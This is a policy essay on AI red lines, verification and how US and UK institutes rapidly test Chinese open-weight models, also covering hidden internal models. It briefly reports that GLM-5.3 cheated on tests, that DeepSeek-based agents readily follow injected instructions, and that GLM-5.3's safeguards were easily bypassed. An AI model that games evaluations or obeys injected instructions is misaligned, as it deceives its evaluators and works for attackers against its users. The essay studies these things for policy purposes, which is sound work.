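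The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states exploit such gaps. A fait accompli is a limited gain that a state takes in the hope that its opponent will accept the loss instead of escalating. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman counted 112 times since 1918 that states seized territory this way, and only 13 times that a publicly declared threat made the other side hand territory over. In later work on crises such as the Berlin blockade, he argued that red lines invite these moves when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

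AI red lines can easily have all four faults. A threshold of 50% on a test is arbitrary, because a model that scores 49% is hardly safer. A rule about releasing models is incomplete if the developer can use the same model internally. Crossing an AI red line can also be harder to reverse than seizing land. An army can sometimes retake lost territory, but nobody can make researchers forget a method or recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so punishing a violation would mainly deter the next one.

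Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that an explicit red line can make a threat more credible but also lets an opponent safely come right up to it, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on that vagueness when they defend an inexact red line for sabotage. Vagueness may work for threats between two governments, but it would work badly for a treaty, because thousands of engineers would have to know whether they were complying.

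### The Syrian red line

In August 2012 President Obama said that his thinking on Syria's civil war would change if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" started moving around or being used. That wording did not clearly cover smaller amounts. By June 2013 American intelligence had concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people. The White House responded by promising more military aid to the rebels.

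On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other estimates were lower. UN inspectors who were already in Damascus to investigate earlier reports of chemical attacks soon confirmed the use of sarin. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them after Britain's Parliament voted against taking part. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

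Critics say Obama's hesitation taught other governments to ignore American threats. His defenders say the threat led Syria to give up far more chemical weapons than bombing could have destroyed. Both sides have a case, since Syria surrendered most of its stockpile, but its forces went on to drop chlorine and used sarin again in 2017, after which Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base. It is harder to establish whether the episode weakened American threats elsewhere. Daryl Press found in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in several earlier crises judged threats mainly by an opponent's current power and interests, not by its past conduct.

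The conditions for enforcing the red line against the Syrian government were unusually good. Hundreds of victims had recognisable symptoms, rocket parts lay in the streets, and inspectors could collect soil and blood samples. The case against the government was strong within weeks, and the remaining doubt was mostly about whether anyone would act.

Doubt about whether others would detect a crossing can weaken a red line as much as doubt about whether they would respond, and with a secret AI project the doubt would be mostly about detection. Suppose a state would gain 20 units by crossing a line and lose 100 if others caught and punished it. Crossing is worthwhile if the chance of punishment is below 20%. If others are 90% likely to detect a crossing but only 15% likely to respond to one they detect, the chance of punishment is 0.90 × 0.15, or 13.5%. It is also 13.5% if they are 15% likely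 to detect a crossing and 90% likely to respond. In that second case, tough speeches about consequences would raise the chance of punishment very little, because it can't exceed the 15% chance of detection.

### The case against arms control for AI

The Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, could check compliance. It cites treaties including the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, as proof that rivals can agree. But that treaty also shows how red lines can fail without inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme for years, and Western governments learned its scale largely from defectors.

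Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that an IAEA for AI could work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors would have to examine systems closely. But AI runs through so much of a country's economy and armed forces that close inspection would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear inspections pose less of this problem, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

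One proposal is for governments to stop trying to control AI itself and instead make military AI easier to recognise. The superpowers did something similar by accident with long-range missiles. In the 1960s they deployed missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

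A small group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call a cartel, would set the standards. Members might put cryptographic marks in military AI systems, run them on distinct hardware or require them to keep a human-readable record of their reasoning. The cartel would audit its members and refuse to supply military AI to outsiders that did not comply. Vaynman and Volpe think neither the United States acting alone nor a US pact with China would be enough, because too many other states and companies matter.

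Proponents of international red lines expect companies to join an agreement for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also large customers for AI and could limit their purchases to companies that join.

The cartel's marks identify only the military systems that states choose to mark, so an unmarked system may still be military. Audits might catch a cheat, but auditors would face the same secrecy that makes ordinary arms control so difficult. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel is possible only if nobody can keep a secret advantage for long and if the advantage is limited. They assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible to other companies and governments. A hidden capability jump would break those assumptions, so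 the cartel offers the least protection when a government has had no warning.

### Whether inspectors could check without seeing everything

People who think verification is feasible mostly propose inspecting chips before models. Yonadav Shavit described one such scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can quietly collect a large number.
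2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps records of its training runs.
4. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the records, using equipment that both sides trust.

If the checks worked, inspectors could confirm that a training run had stayed within agreed rules without obtaining the model or its data. This would answer part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, which assumes that verification means disclosure. Mauricio Baker similarly concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that enough preparation could reduce the problems to a size that nuclear negotiators have managed before. Governments would need to develop the tools and start a partial inspection system years before they wanted a full one.

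The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which IDAIS issued at a later meeting in Venice, offers another way to protect secrets. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. An international body would set standards for how states enforce this at home, and states could deny market access to those that fell short. The United States and China would then not need to inspect each other's laboratories. But each government would rely on its rival's regulator, which might be under orders to ignore a forbidden project if it belonged to the state.

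Any inspection scheme is less likely to catch a secret project that finishes quickly. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a project. One that needs two years has about an 8% chance of escaping them (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08), one that needs six months has a 53% chance, and one that needs three months has a 73% chance. Faster research therefore weakens a red line even if inspectors are as good as before. Chip tracking could also miss an algorithmic breakthrough that needed few chips.

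Inspectors can be useful even when they find nothing, because a government that wants to cheat may have to get rid of them. When North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, other governments could tell that something had changed at its reactor. This is about as near as arms control comes to Schelling's garrison. Those governments then had almost four years to act before the first North Korean nuclear test, but they did not prevent it.

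## Testing foreign models as soon as they are released

Testing a rival's published model does not require the rival's permission, so it is possible even if inspectors never get inside the rival's laboratory. Such tests can quickly show what anyone with the model can now do, but they cannot reveal models the rival has kept internal.

Two government bodies regularly publish such tests: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models before release, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). No Chinese company is among them, so testing of a Chinese model normally starts on release day.

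### From download to report

Testers of an open-weight model begin by downloading it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes this process for a model released on June 16, 2026 by Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. Running a model this way keeps its developer from seeing the test questions.

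A badly configured model can look weaker than it is, so CAISI repeated two tests, one in science and one in mathematics, whose results Z.ai had already published. It reproduced the scores, which also suggested that running a compressed version of the model had reduced performance little. Z.ai seems to give its own customers the same compressed version.

Choosing the tests is harder, because questions from public benchmarks circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. CAISI uses both public and private tests, and their results can differ. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a public test of software repairs, DeepSeek scored 74% and Opus 79%. On a private test, in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its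 own report, but with one about eight months old on CAISI's.

CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that favored American models. The wider gap on the private test does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because rewriting a program and repairing one are different skills. Outsiders also have to take a private test largely on trust.

Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. Scores depend on the instructions a model receives, the tools it can use and how long it may work. When CAISI left out a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10%. On tasks that required models to act on their own, CAISI ran every model with the same simple software. It also capped their effort, in some tests at 300 messages per task. Equal limits make the comparison fair, but an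 attacker can run a model for as long as they can afford to.

After comparing the results with those of known models, the testers write them up and get permission to publish, which can take a while. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published the assessment on July 17, so nine of the 31 days between the model's release and the public assessment came after the work was complete.

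### What 400 points means

CAISI combines a model's results into one score with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of successes and failures. On the scale CAISI publishes, the chance that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ) / 400))

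Chess ratings use the same formula. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Every 400 points of extra ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. How much this raises the success rate depends on the model's starting rate.

| Success rate | Odds | Odds with 400 more points | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
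| 5% | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

In the May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 749. Its margin of error is 46 points and DeepSeek's is 28, so their ranges overlap and it is uncertain which of the two is stronger.

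The method is useful when time is short because evaluators do not have to run a model on every test. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of one cyber benchmark and estimated its result on the rest.

But a single score per model is a crude summary. The formula assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty, so a model that does better on some will do better on all of them. A model that was excellent at breaking into networks and mediocre at everything else would get a middling score. In the DeepSeek evaluation, cyber skills counted for only a fifth of the total, alongside software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI calculated a separate cyber score for GLM-5.2, which solves part of the problem. CAISI also often expresses scores as months behind the best American models, which ranks a model relative to others but doesn't show whether it has crossed an absolute threshold.

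### Five assessments

CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models from September 2025 to July 2026 included these:

| Model | Release date | Publication date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | September 30, 2025 | Behind the best American models on almost every test, and much easier to hijack |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
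| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber skills like those of an American model from February |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | Better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, but well below the best American models |

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. This vulnerability mainly endangers people who use the model, and it reveals little about what a hostile state could do with it.

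The same announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates". A department that promotes American AI and also grades its competitors has an obvious conflict of interest. But CAISI has also published results less favorable to American models. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also hasn't exaggerated every Chinese release. CAISI (2025) noted that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month.

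Britain published nothing of this kind until July 2026, when UK AISI released its first public comparison along with its joint assessment of Kimi K3. A month earlier, CNAS had complained that UK AISI's extensive published work had never mentioned a Chinese model.

### Kimi K3 in seven days

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and UK AISI tested the model together and published their results on July 23, when outsiders still could not download it. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a selection of cyber tests and did not assess other skills, such as biology (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

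One test was a public benchmark of 41 tasks in which a model receives a known software flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, which the strongest models reached on about 20 tasks.

The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

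One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten separate networks like this one would have a 65% chance of succeeding against at least one. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The overall cyber score needs more caution. For other models, the institutes combined results from many tasks covering several skills, but for Kimi K3 they had only the 41-task benchmark, so they reported a wider margin of error. In a simplified example, a model that solved half the tasks on a 41-task pass-or-fail test would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or 110 points on CAISI's scale. With 285 tasks, the size of one of CAISI's own cyber benchmarks, the margin would be about 6 percentage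 points, or 40 points on the scale.

More tasks of the same kind would not have shown how good Kimi K3 is at finding unknown flaws, because the benchmark gives the model a flaw to work on. Finding unknown flaws may matter more in a surprise attack. Scores also depend on the set-up. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, gave that model 21.4% on the same benchmark, not 24%. The difference is small compared with Kimi K3's eight-point lead, but it would matter if a government had set a trigger at 23%.

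The broad ranking looks sound, since Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and scored well below the best American models on both tests. That was useful to know a week after Kimi K3 had astonished people by leading a test of front-end coding, because a quick official test can reassure a government as well as alarm it.

### The 72-hour proposal

Two institutes took seven days to assess Kimi K3, and they covered only one subject. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Any classified parts would be ready for officials, and for allies where appropriate, within 96 hours. The rule would cover new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The department would announce in advance which developers' models it would test, and would use a standard set of tests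 prepared with the departments of Defense, Energy and State.

CNAS believes CAISI could already do this if its leaders ordered it to, but also asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year. If the seven developers each released four major models a year, CAISI would have a new model to test about every 13 days and between $360,000 and $710,000 to spend on each. Running the tests would use little of that. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten would cost $460. Most of the money would presumably go on staff and on tests that developers have not seen.

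The case for testing quickly is that companies start building on a new model straight away, so a late warning means expensive changes. CNAS argues that even a preliminary assessment is better than none. For this purpose, 72 hours makes sense, and the minimum tests CNAS would require are suitable because they cover hijacking, censorship and how easily users can talk the model out of its safeguards.

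Those tests would do less to reveal a capability jump. CNAS expects the assessments to cover capabilities too, but a hurried agency might finish the required tests and postpone the rest. A model could pass all three and still be able to break into a power company. If the aim is protection against surprise, the required tests should include at least one demanding test of attack skills, even if the first result is rough.

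### The June order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409. According to the Journal's account, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. The Journal linked the decision to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

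The reported pause seemed to conflict with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which CAISI is supposed to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official to ask that CAISI be allowed to keep publishing as far as possible, arguing that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

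CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks later and the Kimi K3 one six days after that, so any pause on Chinese models was short. But the episode exposed a weakness in the 72-hour plan. Officials can drop a deadline that rests on an instruction from the commerce secretary as easily as they set it, and they might do so just when a result is frightening enough that they want it secret. The government could still act on a secret result, but water companies, hospitals and foreign governments, which run many of the networks at risk, would not know about it.

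### How far to trust a fast result

A rushed test can make a model look weaker than it is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reports that its tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because the testers made no special effort to get their best performance. The results also varied with the kind of test. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the leading closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks.

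Other errors make a model look stronger. Within nine days of GLM-5.2's release, two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it on par with leading American models at investigating intrusions and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI later estimated that the model's cyber skills were about four months behind. The firms measured different skills, so both results may be right, but an official who read only the firms' results might have concluded that the gap was gone.

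Models can also cheat on tests, as Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did when the AI security firm Irregular tested it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A scoring program that checks only the final answer counts a cheat as a success, so somebody has to read the record of what the model did, and a 72-hour deadline may not allow time for that. GLM-5.3 also had successes that cheating did not explain, completing 3 of 13 complex cyberattacks at least once in separate simulations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result so far for an openly available model.

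GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a careful assessment can go out of date. Z.ai announced it on August 14, two months after releasing GLM-5.2 and only four weeks after CAISI's assessment of the older model appeared. Z.ai's description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. Those gains included scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2's on tests of turning flaws into attacks, and Z.ai admits that cyber skills grew faster than it expected. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超　IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured more than a doubling.

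Anyone else with the weights could have tried the same thing. Few hackers have Z.ai's data and engineers, but a foreign intelligence service might. CAISI tests models in the form their developers publish and has not tried versions with the trained-in refusals removed. It describes its findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Its capability scores are likewise best read as a minimum for what a well-funded group could get out of the weights within a few months.

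A rough score after three days would be enough to justify starting the cheapest defensive steps, though not the most disruptive ones. CAISI could publish a preliminary figure, state which skills it had not tested, and correct the figure later.

Closed American models are harder for other governments to test. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that in June 2026 Washington was blocking foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems. Chinese testers who did get access would send their questions to an American company, which could study the questions or close the account. They would also face the safeguards that developers switch off for CAISI, so they would probably underestimate what the American government can do with the same model.

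### After the weights are public

When the developer of a closed model discovers misuse, it can ban the user, add a filter or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The safeguards trained into the model remain, but they are easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but CAISI and UK AISI agree that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

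A government can still control its own purchases. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The ban protects these agencies from flaws in the model, but it does not stop an attacker from running a copy elsewhere.

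Much of the concern in Congress is about American companies that already depend on Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Under five headings, it recommends that Congress and the government build an American alternative, find out which models are running where, share threat information and strengthen defences, penalise developers who copy American models illicitly, and set lasting rules with allies.

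The committees compare the problem to telecoms equipment from Huawei. Congress was warned about it in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. An AI model is harder to trace because a company can rename it and build it into another product. A register of which models run where would therefore make future test results more useful, because officials would know whom to contact. But the register would not list attackers who use the models. The committees' foreword describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

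The committees also write that nobody can still assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity. Published estimates are close to that figure. UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for the models it tested in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3. UK AISI calls this gap preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before similar skills become available to everyone. By Anthropic's count, the selected organisations that received Mythos early used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

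Developers can allow a little more time for testing by delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing it and used the time for safety tests with outside security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI's assessment came out on September 17, nearly three weeks after that delay was due to end. Defenders such as banks and ministries could use GLM-5.3 to look for vulnerabilities in their own software as soon as the weights were released, without waiting for the assessment.

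## Models that are never released

Testing foreign models on release misses any model that a rival is still keeping private. If a rival finishes a dangerous model in January and releases it in July, it has six months to use the model against networks that nobody has strengthened. If the rival releases a weaker model and keeps a stronger one, an accurate test of the weaker model might mislead officials into relaxing. British and American testers placed Kimi K3 well below the best American models, but their tests did not show what other models Moonshot had.

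### Four kinds of unreleased model

Developers hold models back for different reasons, and the reason affects how long a model stays out of foreign testers' reach.

| Kind | Example | Who can examine it | Effect on a release-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awaiting release | A finished model in safety testing | The developer and testers it invites | The rule applies late |
| Released to chosen users | Claude Mythos Preview | Those users, including some governments | Other governments know about the model but cannot test it |
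| Kept for internal research | The version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis | The developer and evaluators it admits | The rule does not apply |
| Built for a state | Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in 2025 for American security agencies | The state and its supplier | The rule does not apply |

Among unreleased models, those awaiting release are the least worrying, because their developers want customers and will usually show them within months. A research model may never be released, but its effects can still appear in another form. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The following decade would then bring a century of progress, which could make missile submarines easier to find. A navy could deploy the new sensors even if nobody releases the model that helped design them.

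### Evidence from American companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release the strongest models safely, and some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The companies could then sell products for fields such as science and mathematics without releasing the underlying models, and foreign testers could examine only those products.

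The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes the gap, and some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

Better measurements come from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. The margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

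Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make that argument hard to sustain. A foreign analyst without METR's access could therefore have missed a lasting acceleration while reading every public score correctly.

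The gap between internal and public models can be small. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal models in METR's chart share dates with public ones and score less than two points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. These internal models may be other versions of the public ones. A company can also have a hidden advantage with a public model by running it on far more computing power than its customers can afford.

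### What outsiders know about Chinese developers

The evidence about unreleased Chinese models is mostly indirect. Every developer has a working model before releasing it, so Chinese companies certainly have internal models at times. Some also keep finished models closed, as Alibaba has done with several of its largest Qwen models. Neither fact shows that anyone in China is hiding a model much stronger than those already available.

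In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says that Chinese developers may well have very good private models and that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, doubts in the same article that China has the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier.

Hamal's point makes a large hidden lead less likely, since a company short of chips would struggle to train a very large model in secret while serving its customers. The point applies less to an algorithmic breakthrough that needs few chips. Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to publish their best work, because open-weight releases have won them users abroad. But the government could order them not to publish, and foreigners might not learn of the order.

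### What a six-month lead would mean

METR measures AI progress partly by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. If a developer's internal models are *L* months ahead of the public ones and improve at the same pace, they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

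2^(L / 3.6)

A six-month lead gives 2^(6 / 3.6), or about 3.2.

| Hidden lead | Tasks longer by a factor of | Horizon, if public models reach 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 | 31 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 272 hours |

When the best public model can manage a little over three days' work, a hidden model with a six-month lead would have an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person about two working weeks.

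The calculation assumes that the doubling time is right, that it holds inside the laboratory and that it continues for the whole period. The first assumption looks fairly safe. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, so the factor for six months would be between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons were much less certain. One kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27 hours might be 12 or 62.

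The internal pace is harder to judge. If a laboratory's horizon doubled every three months, a six-month lead would mean tasks four times as long. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving twice as fast does not justify halving the 3.6-month doubling time, because that finding uses a different index and compares Anthropic with its own past, and the 3.6 months already reflects recent public models.

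Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship is steadier for tasks longer than half an hour, so the problem is less serious for today's models.

A bigger difficulty is that METR-style extrapolations may overstate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those AI completes at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Progress on OpenAI's real tasks was also much slower than extrapolated, so a six-month lead may be worth less than a factor of 3.2 on messy work.

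METR's trend covers tasks whose results a computer can check, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do worse when success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. It is easy to check whether an attacker has broken into a computer, so the estimate may be more realistic for cyberattacks than for planning a war.

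The value of a hidden lead also depends on how good the rival's public models are. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, estimated that the United States led China by six to nine months. If he was right, a Chinese laboratory hiding a model six months ahead of China's public ones would roughly match the best public American models, and American officials could learn what to expect by testing those. An American laboratory with the same hidden lead would have a model that no foreign government could test or buy an equivalent of.

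### Rules that reach internal models at home

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of those internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. This gives officials some notice of a model that nobody outside the company has used. But the company writes the assessment, and the state does not test the model.

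The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing done before a company offers a model in Europe. But a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The Act's voluntary code of practice also includes risk assessment throughout a model's development. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but no Chinese developer.

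China has a similar gap. Its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public.

Evaluators inside a company can learn more than any of these rules require it to disclose. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, the company thought it plausible that the overall speed-up did exceed two. The public learned of this doubt only because METR had seen both versions. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

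Even so, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other developers, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

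None of these arrangements would give outsiders access to a foreign rival's laboratory. California can fine a company that does business there, and the EU can bar one from its market, but neither has much power over a laboratory that sells nothing abroad. METR can examine a laboratory only if invited. Neither a Chinese military institute nor an American intelligence agency would have a duty to tell foreigners about a powerful model it had. Disclosure also partly benefits rivals, since the Chinese government can read METR's findings about Anthropic, while the US government has no comparable account of a Chinese laboratory.

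### Governments without access to Mythos

Claude Mythos showed how governments react when they know about a powerful model but cannot examine it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, including the US government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the NSA was among the users, and the company briefed American officials before the announcement. Britain's AISI also assessed the model. EU regulators had no access, and The Decoder reports that the lack of technical detail made it harder for them to judge the risk or decide which defences to improve first. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin nonprofit KIRA, said Europe had no plan for getting access.

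A US government order then took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company, from using the models. Anthropic complied by switching them off for everyone. The order did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

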